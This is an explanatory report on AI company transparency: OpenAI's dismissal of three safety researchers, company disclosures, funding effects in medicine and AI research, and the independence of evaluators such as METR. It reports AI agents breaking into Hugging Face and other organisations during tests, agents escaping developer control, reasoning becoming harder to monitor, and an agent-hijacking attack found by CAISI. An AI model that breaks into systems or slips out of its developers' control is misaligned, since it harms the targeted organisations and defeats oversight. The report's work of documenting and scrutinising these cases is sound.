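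Turner's case shows how an expert's objection can stay inside a company. If he had kept his job and said nothing, the public would probably never have learned that one of Google's safety researchers had offered the company alternative terms. The case does not show that Google suppressed a safety finding.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also control what outsiders learn by restricting whom its researchers may talk to. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, withdrew a policy under which departing employees who didn't cooperate could lose their shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That April, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

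On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date, and Hindustan Times has the fullest account of what led to the dismissals.

Balesni and Korbak were known for their work on the reasoning that some models write down before they answer. Researchers read this text for signs that a model is planning to misbehave. In the summer of 2026, employees at several AI companies discussed new designs for models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar one. Balesni says he removed company secrets before sharing his version with Greenblatt, and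 that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

METR hired Greenblatt to help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access, while OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

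On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says it objected to how he had communicated with METR but put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one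 sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR each researcher had broken the rules more than once. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company didn't object to Wang's access to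 the email account in itself. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information the three mishandled.

OpenAI had good reason to investigate a leak about the design of its newest model. Disappearing messages would also worry any investigator, although Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Any evidence they destroyed could have cleared the researchers as easily as incriminated them. But OpenAI fired three outspoken critics at once and, they say, gave none of them a written explanation. The public evidence doesn't settle why it fired them, and both sides may be partly right, because a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it.

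The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, asking the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field. OpenAI said it strongly agreed, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that it would have said so whatever it believed. He thinks a better test is whether OpenAI grants another request in the letter, for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

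Their worst fear, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, hasn't come true. OpenAI named METR and three other outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November, though critics say the programme offers less access than Altman had promised. The effect on other employees is harder to measure. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, but he is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. His claim is plausible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss him, because employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

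Twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal.

### Damaging facts that companies published themselves

Company labs also publish findings that make them look bad. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One model had released a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, let METR and Redwood Research examine some of its internal records, and discussed the incident at a security conference. It also reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its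 predecessor's.

In August, members of Congress cited these disclosures when they demanded new laws, and called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine", according to Common Dreams. The companies gave their critics this material themselves, so they do not suppress every embarrassing result.

A company deserves less credit for a disclosure if the facts would have come out anyway. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident secret. Once one company has admitted such a failure, others may also find it easier to admit theirs. OpenAI now defends itself by saying that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem.

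A company can also disclose an incident but leave out the worst part. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers say that OpenAI's 31 August letter to Congress about the attack didn't mention these warnings. The exchange may be the most important evidence in the case on whether commercial pressure affected safety.

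OpenAI also limited what others could see. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. In September Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), which had led the congressional inquiry, complained that OpenAI hadn't released the logs of the attack. OpenAI may have had a good reason to withhold them, since they might help other attackers or reveal trade secrets. But without the logs, outsiders have to rely on summaries by OpenAI and the investigators it gave access to.

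### What would show how much companies withhold?

Published papers don't show how many unfavourable findings a company withholds. If a company publishes ten studies that make its models look bad, readers can't tell whether it carried out 12 such studies or 100. Reports of censorship don't reveal the total either, because they depend on somebody being willing to speak. Reporters also have nothing to find when a researcher quietly softens a conclusion or never proposes a study that managers would dislike.

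A public register could show how many safety studies a company runs, including those it never publishes. Medical researchers record clinical trials in public registers before they enrol patients, so anyone can later see which trials never reported a result. AI companies could do the same for the safety tests they plan to run on each new model. If a company registered 40 tests and published 31, outsiders could ask about the other nine.

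Registration would suit some kinds of research better than others. AI researchers often try dozens of small experiments in a week, and registering them all would be pointless. A company might also run a test privately first and register it only if the result looked good. Titles could reveal product plans, although an outside body could keep the entries confidential for a year before publishing them. Even a complete register would only show that a result was missing, and readers would still have to find out why.

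Court cases can reveal what a company knew, because a judge can order it to hand over documents. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. His office also says in the complaint that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had investigated the incidents openly and was cooperating with the attorney general. No court has tested the allegations yet, but the case may force OpenAI to produce some of its records.

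Records disclosed in lawsuits would be strong evidence about the incidents in dispute but poor evidence about how companies normally behave, because people sue when something has gone badly wrong and lawyers look for documents that help their side. Many cases also settle before the public sees much.

When an employee gives information to a regulator in a protected disclosure, the law forbids the company to retaliate, even if it considers the information confidential. Whistleblower Network News reports that anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in 2024. Senators then asked Altman whether the company's employment agreements had discouraged staff from reporting risks. The same year, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking companies not to retaliate against people who publish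 confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half of the signatories were anonymous.

Companies can reasonably object that public disclosure may expose secrets unrelated to safety. A confidential report to a regulator largely avoids this. An employee may also misread a document or see only one team's results. A regulator with the power to demand records could check the employee's claim by asking the company for every test it ran.

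## Does company money change what outside researchers study and find?

Studies of drugs and medical devices favour the product more often when its manufacturer pays for them, and researchers have measured this funding effect many times. In AI, researchers have mainly counted how much company money reaches universities and how often the recipients declare it. Those counts are weaker evidence that money changes findings, because a researcher can accept a company's grant and still report that its product is dangerous. The medical research also helps explain how money changes results, often without anyone lying.

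### The funding effect in medicine

Cochrane is an international network that combines the results of medical studies. For its review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), five researchers collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

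| Outcome | Company-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 studies without company sponsorship found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence for this figure as moderate and the quality of the evidence on conclusions as low.

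The figure for harms is the most relevant to safety research but the least certain. Only four papers measured it, and the reviewers rated that evidence as very low in quality. Company-sponsored studies might report favourable results on harms anywhere from a third less often to nearly three times as often as other studies. The review therefore does not establish that company money hides harms in medicine.

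Some of the bias seems to enter when researchers write up their results, since company-sponsored studies were less likely to reach conclusions that matched their own data (last row). Similarly, Google's reviewers asked for a more positive tone in a paper in 2020 but left the data alone. A careful reader can sometimes catch this kind of bias by comparing the results with the conclusion.

Company-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that there was an industry bias these checks couldn't explain.

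A more innocent explanation is that companies pay to test the drugs they expect to work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of the 106 trials with mixed funding. These percentages are high, but a company that has already tested a drug for years should be fairly good at predicting whether it will succeed.

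### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compared trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors, to separate the effect of money from the choice of drug. For example, Wyeth, which introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993, paid for 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor was more effective in 12 of them. Three other trials compared the same two drugs without Wyeth as the sole funder, and Effexor was more effective in only one.

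Oostrom collected randomized trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer was involved. Its advantage over the other treatments in the trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger, on a base of 0.35.

She found no sign that this advantage came from the features of trial design she could measure, such as dose, trial length or how ill the patients were. Most of it arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The advantage shrank when she added unpublished trials to the data.

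The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. Other practices changed around the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decrease. Still, this is some of the best evidence for a public register of AI safety tests, because it suggests that registration can reduce the bias as well as reveal missing results.

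Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker ones for comparison, which explains part of the raw difference between company-funded and other trials. Her 49% figure excludes this effect because it compares trials of the same drugs.

### How money can tilt an honest field

A company can also influence a field by choosing which honest researchers to fund. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats, which doctors prescribed hoping to prevent heart attacks.

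In the late 1970s, cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown of Harvard warned that the drugs could make an irregular heartbeat worse, and his colleagues wanted trials that counted deaths. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle favoured checking whether a drug made the heartbeat more regular, which took days or weeks. Counting deaths took years and cost far more.

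Drug companies funded both Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth did not change his views, and he kept his funding. He published a great deal and chaired an industry-organised conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. His method gradually became standard, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, they had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

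Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. Morganroth could truthfully say he had held the same opinions before any company paid him, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. The companies changed the balance of the field by enabling one side to do more research.

Company funding can lower the share of studies that report harm without anyone altering a result. In a hypothetical example, two groups test AI models for harm, and each publishes 100 studies. One group's method detects harm in 60% of its studies and the other's in 30%, so 90 of the 200 studies, or 45%, report harm. A company then funds the second group, which triples its output. Now 150 of 400 studies report harm, or 37.5%.

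A public funder might try to restore the balance by paying for another 200 studies. The outcome depends on who gets the money.

| Situation | Studies by the 60% group | Studies by the 30% group | Share reporting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No company funding | 100 | 100 | 45% |
| Company funds the 30% group | 100 | 300 | 37.5% |
| Public money then goes to the more productive group | 100 | 500 | 35% |
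| Public money is instead split equally | 200 | 400 | 40% |

Rewarding the more productive group makes the imbalance worse here, because company money made that group more productive. Holman and Bruner found the same thing in a computer simulation of 20 researchers choosing between a drug and no treatment. Patients recovered 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, but some researchers used methods that made the drug look better than it was. The simulated company funded only those researchers.

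Funding had a second effect in the simulation, because new researchers copied the methods of existing ones. The chance of copying a given researcher equalled that researcher's share of all the experiments. In the AI example, three-quarters of newcomers would learn the method that detects less harm. Even modest company funding made the simulated researchers less likely to settle on the right answer. Independent grants for the most productive researchers made the problem worse, but they helped when the funder ignored company-funded work in judging productivity.

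The simulated researchers were perfectly rational and money never affected their judgement, so hidden corruption can't explain the result. But a simulation can only show that such a result is possible. This one requires researchers to disagree about methods, since a company can't pick a favourable method if everyone uses the same one.

Many social media experiments ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in 2025 that these experiments can underestimate harm that builds up over years. A company that funded them could therefore get results that understate harm without asking anyone to change a finding.

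The more sensitive method isn't always better, because it may raise false alarms. A charity worried about AI could also bias the field by funding only the group that finds more harm.

### How much company money reaches AI researchers

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), Gnewuch and Ruas looked for company funding in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences up to 2022. They relied mainly on the acknowledgements, where researchers thank their funders. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

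| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or nonprofit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The true share of company funding is probably higher, because researchers sometimes forget to acknowledge it. A paper by a company's own employees may also have no funding statement and so count as unfunded. The sample leaves out NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, because the database didn't include it.

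Company-funded papers get more citations, but this doesn't show that the money caused the extra citations. Companies may fund researchers who are already well known, and their money may pay for software that other researchers later cite. The correlation between funding and citations was only 0.133. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which means funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas give the figure as 13.3%, which is the unsquared correlation.

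The paper's title also refers to "greater insularity", meaning that company-funded papers tend to cite one another. They did so about two percentage points more than average, but by the same measure, publicly funded papers and unfunded papers were even more likely to cite their own group. The study is better evidence that company-funded research attracts attention than that it is insular.

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched the published CVs of computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from 14 technology companies, including Google and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received at least one. Among the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had.

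The researchers couldn't establish the funding of another 118 professors. The overall share who had taken company money would be 29% if none of those professors had, and 73% if all of them had. A single award at any point in a career was enough to count, so the figures don't show how much anyone depended on the companies.

Among all the professors working on AI, 48 of 83 (58%) had received company money, the same share as among those working on ethics. The ethics figure therefore doesn't show that companies singled out their potential critics, since they may have been funding AI research in general. The four universities are among the richest and best connected, as Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

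### The comparison with tobacco

Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with the tobacco industry, which began funding research after scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the early 1950s. By 1986, the industry's research council had spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was sound, but most of it did not address the health effects of smoking. The people who chose the projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They favoured research into other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping pet birds.

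The comparison with medicine shows that a company can support good science and still steer researchers away from the question that matters. Peer review is not enough to prevent this, since medical journals had it throughout.

There are good objections to comparing technology companies with tobacco companies, and Abdalla and Abdalla raise several. They say that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which isn't true of tobacco companies. It is also much harder to show that an algorithm has damaged a democracy than that cigarettes have killed a smoker. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' motives, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no comparable records from technology companies and don't claim that those companies influence research deliberately.

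"The Grey Hoodie Project" says that it uses tobacco as a comparison partly because of the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. That reaction may persuade complacent readers to take the problem seriously, but disgust at cigarette companies isn't evidence about Google. The comparison is most useful as a list of things to look for.

When a campaign group criticised Google's influence on academics, Google cast doubt on the group by pointing out that it had funding from Oracle, a rival. If that was a fair reason for caution, so is Google's funding of research.

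### Undeclared ties in social media research

The most detailed recent study of undeclared ties is about social media, a field related to AI safety. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and associated journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them, or collaborated with their employees.

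In 49% of the papers, at least one author had an industry tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. Only 20% of the papers showed any industry tie, even counting the authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. The researchers thought 42% of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests should have included a disclosure.

Some of these ties are weak. Writing a paper with a Microsoft employee counts, even if no money changed hands and the new paper is about a different company's platform. But the researchers probably missed many stronger ones. When they checked journal editors' CVs, public records showed company funding for only 14% of the years in which the editors had received it.

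They also estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie somewhere among the authors, editors or reviewers. This depends on an assumption, because most reviewers are anonymous. Of the 82 reviewers whose names the journals had published, 29.9% had a recent tie. The researchers assumed that anonymous reviewers had ties at the same rate and that each paper had two of them. The chance that at least one had a tie is then

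1 − (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 0.51.

The study reports known ties among authors or editors for 194 of 295 papers, which leaves 101. If 51% of those had a reviewer with a tie, the total would be about 245 papers, or 83%. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9% (range 74% to 85%). Reviewers who agree to be named may differ from those who don't. If anonymous reviewers had ties only half as often as named ones, the total would be about 75%, so most of the estimate comes from ties among authors and editors.

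A tie to industry doesn't show that anyone's judgement changed, so "80% had a tie" is a safer summary than "industry influenced 80%". Outsiders can't easily check the figures because the researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it.

The pattern of company ties fits industrial selection. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The study can't show whether companies drew researchers towards the first subject or chose people who already studied it.

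### What grant terms and disclosure can't fix

Companies can support outside researchers with computing power, data and access to models as well as money. A researcher who depends on a company for access to its model may hesitate to annoy the company, even if a contract guarantees the freedom to publish.

Someone outside the company can also choose the projects. Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. Sharing the choice of projects can limit a company's power to pick favourable methods, although the subject may still suit the company. Toyota itself chose the projects for its university grants.

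Holman and Bruner discuss guidelines that advise researchers to seek varied funding, protect whistle-blowers, insist on the freedom to publish and accept independent oversight. They support these measures but argue that even perfect compliance wouldn't prevent industrial selection. Companies could offer excellent terms on every grant and still choose researchers whose methods rarely find harm.

Disclosure has the same weakness. If the second group in the AI example declares its company funding on all 300 papers, 37.5% of the studies will still report harm. Readers who discount the funded papers still can't read the studies the first group would have done with the same money.

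Disclosure rules also differ between journals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used a period of three years for *Nature*, four for *PNAS* and five for *Science*. A researcher whose company grant ended four and a half years ago would have to declare it in *Science* but not in *Nature* or *PNAS*.

Readers also learn little from declarations on individual papers about who organises and pays for a conference. Abdalla and Abdalla found that Google had sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in each of the three years they checked. FAccT publishes a statement on sponsorship, but they doubted that this prevents unconscious bias. At NeurIPS, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent tie to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on finance, and its organisers included four heads of AI at big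 banks.

Abdalla and Abdalla would rather end or severely restrict financial relationships than rely on disclosure. This would deal with selection more directly, but it could keep outsiders from studying the systems that matter most. They accept that critical research is nearly impossible without access and suggest that governments require companies to provide it.

### How to test for a funding effect in AI safety

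None of these AI and social media studies measures a funding effect in AI safety. Gnewuch and Ruas counted citations, Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors with company funding, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted company ties and compared topics. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare the safety findings of company-funded researchers with those of other researchers.

Researchers could adapt Oostrom's method by finding cases in which people with different funding ran the same safety test on the same version of a model, then checking whether scores were better when the developer provided the funding. They would need many such cases, which may be hard to find because developers often replace their models. They would also need the unpublished results, since unpublished trials explained most of the funding effect in medicine.

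Deciding which results favour the company would be harder in AI safety research than in drug trials. A company may welcome a frightening result if it makes the model seem powerful or supports a rule the company wants. Tests that compare two companies' models would partly avoid this problem, because each company presumably wants its own model to look safer. Oostrom found a larger funding effect when she compared only industry-funded trials, in which rival manufacturers had opposite interests. A funding effect in AI research might therefore be easiest to detect by comparing tests funded by rival developers.

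## Who checks AI companies' safety claims, and how is their independence judged?

AI developers can invite outside organisations to check their safety claims. These third-party evaluators test the model themselves, or look for gaps in the argument of the developer's safety report. They got little attention until September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies and President Trump encouraged AI companies to find an independent evaluator. A month later, nobody had settled who should pay for this work or how much the evaluators should see, according to CNBC (2026).

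### Who the checkers are and who pays them

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that relies on donations, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research, another small organisation, tests whether models might secretly work against their developers.

Some nonprofits also do paid work for AI companies. Epoch AI, which supplied Stanford HAI's figures on notable models, lists xAI as a client for model evaluations in 2025 and Anthropic as a client for a small benchmark project in 2024. It also lists METR, for help with a software engineering benchmark. Such a list at least lets readers take the payments into account when they judge an evaluator's work.

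Vals AI is a for-profit company that tests how well models perform tasks in particular industries. CNBC reported that the company grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. A firm that wants to keep growing has a reason to stay on good terms with the developers whose models it tests.

Taxpayers fund government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so the institutes don't rely on company fees. They still need companies' cooperation. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share major new models with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, before and after release. The agreement was formal but not binding, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic agree to share their models*.

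CAISI has found serious faults under this arrangement. In July 2025 it worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on someone's behalf. CAISI's experts found two vulnerabilities, which they first thought were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. But when they combined the vulnerabilities with a trick for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. This account comes from OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so the company chose which of CAISI's findings to describe, though this one is unflattering to OpenAI.

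Companies can also hire an auditor. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to have staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, test Anthropic's safeguards and how its models behave. Anthropic said it was paying directly because of "the importance and urgency of this work", but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence depends on more than who pays for the current report. He asked whether an auditor that publishes something unfavourable will stop getting work. An evaluator that charges nothing can face a similar problem, because a company can stop giving it access.

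### METR's donors and free tokens

METR announced in August 2026 that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in total contributions, according to CNBC, citing METR's latest tax filing. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years, but METR is clearly growing fast. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

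METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and, in its *Featured Research*, that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments.

Readers can't trace every dollar to the person who gave it, because the list of donors ends with "many others" and some of the money comes through pooled funds, which combine gifts from several people. METR's confidentiality policy also covers information about funding and relationships with AI companies, which it sorts into six levels of secrecy (METR, 2026). An evaluator needs such a policy to protect developers' secrets, but outsiders could judge METR's independence more easily if all its funding were public.

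METR has become stricter about donations from employees of AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to such donations as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She admitted in the same post that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?*.

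METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which developers normally charge for by the token, a small piece of text. It used roughly $400,000 worth of tokens while investigating the Hugging Face attack, about 3% of its 2024 donations. Free tokens are less tempting than cash because METR can't pay salaries with them.

METR depends more on access to companies' unreleased models and internal records than on the value of the tokens. It lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026, and marks 19 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three were of DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their products as an ordinary customer, but it couldn't examine their unreleased models or internal records.

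### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face investigation is a good test of what an unpaid evaluator can do, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

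OpenAI initially planned for a two-day visit. After METR's staff pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts. METR thinks this made the report much stronger. The episode also shows that an evaluator can get more evidence by writing down what is missing, at least when the company wants a credible result.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". Their independence from OpenAI did not solve this problem, though a larger team with more time might have.

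OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. METR was to study how the agents behaved. OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing another attack, and earlier incidents during training were outside the scope. METR could therefore explain how the agents had organised the attack, but it wasn't asked whether managers had ignored signs of danger. House Democrats later claimed that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the attack. An investigator with a wider scope could have looked for those warnings.

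METR could describe the scope and terms of its work without OpenAI's approval, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

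OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the draft's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. In 2020, Google's managers had asked for a more positive tone in a research paper. Unlike Google's employees, METR's authors were free to refuse, but they write in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with companies and that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders next time. These concerns affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

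This footnote is the clearest documented evidence of a conflict of interest at METR, and the conflict doesn't involve donors. METR admits, as few evaluators would, that its concern for the relationship affected the report's drafting, but says the substance was unaffected. Readers should therefore probably trust the report's facts more than its tone.

OpenAI had even more control over a report two months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated the GPT-5.6 Sol model in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the page, which is useful, but readers still can't know what it would have written without them.

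METR has nevertheless published serious criticism of companies that give it access, which suggests that it isn't only trying to please them. In 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR considered the survey weak evidence about risk because of its sample size and how the questions were framed.

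### Do donors' Anthropic shares compromise METR?

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, accused METR of a financial conflict of interest involving Anthropic and called for a congressional investigation. His post on X got nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Bass claimed that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, helped fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which supported METR. Protos did not verify the claim.

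Bass's argument has several steps, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and his wife gave Anthropic shares to a charitable body | Forbes reported this, and Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in their foundation |
| The shares are worth billions of dollars | Forbes estimated the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026 |
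| People at Anthropic have personal ties to METR's alleged funders | Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and sister of its chief executive, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving |
| Money from the shares reaches METR | METR's funding page names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but its list is incomplete |
| The shares influence METR's findings | Nobody has produced evidence of this |

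Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares hadn't literally gone to his organisation. This answers only a narrow version of the claim, because Coefficient Giving, though legally separate from Good Ventures, has worked with it from the start. In 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. That was before Moskovitz gave away the Anthropic shares, so the grants show a relationship with METR but not that the shares paid for anything.

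Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit from the shares, but a foundation can still have an interest in their price because it can give away more when they rise. If the foundation owned 0.8% of Anthropic and Anthropic were worth $965 billion, the holding would be worth about $7.7 billion. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would then reduce the holding by about $77 million, slightly more than all the commitments METR announced in August. The incentive could be that large, but this is not evidence that anyone at the foundation ever mentioned Anthropic's share price to METR.

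METR's published defence is its conflict-of-interest policy, which Protos quotes. METR has never received payment for assessments that identify a company, and it "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". Its ban on donations from AI company employees is a good rule, but it doesn't mention investors, who may own far more of a company than most employees do. METR could answer the criticism better by publishing which of its large donors hold shares in the companies it assesses.

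Bass suspects METR of being too kind to Anthropic, but donors could also push an evaluator to be too harsh. METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, and people who donate for that purpose may be more impressed by evidence of danger than by a reassuring result. Neither kind of pressure would have to involve a payment from an AI company. METR's critical review of Anthropic's report is evidence against Bass's suspicion, but a single review can't rule out bias in either direction.

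### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed with embedded evaluators

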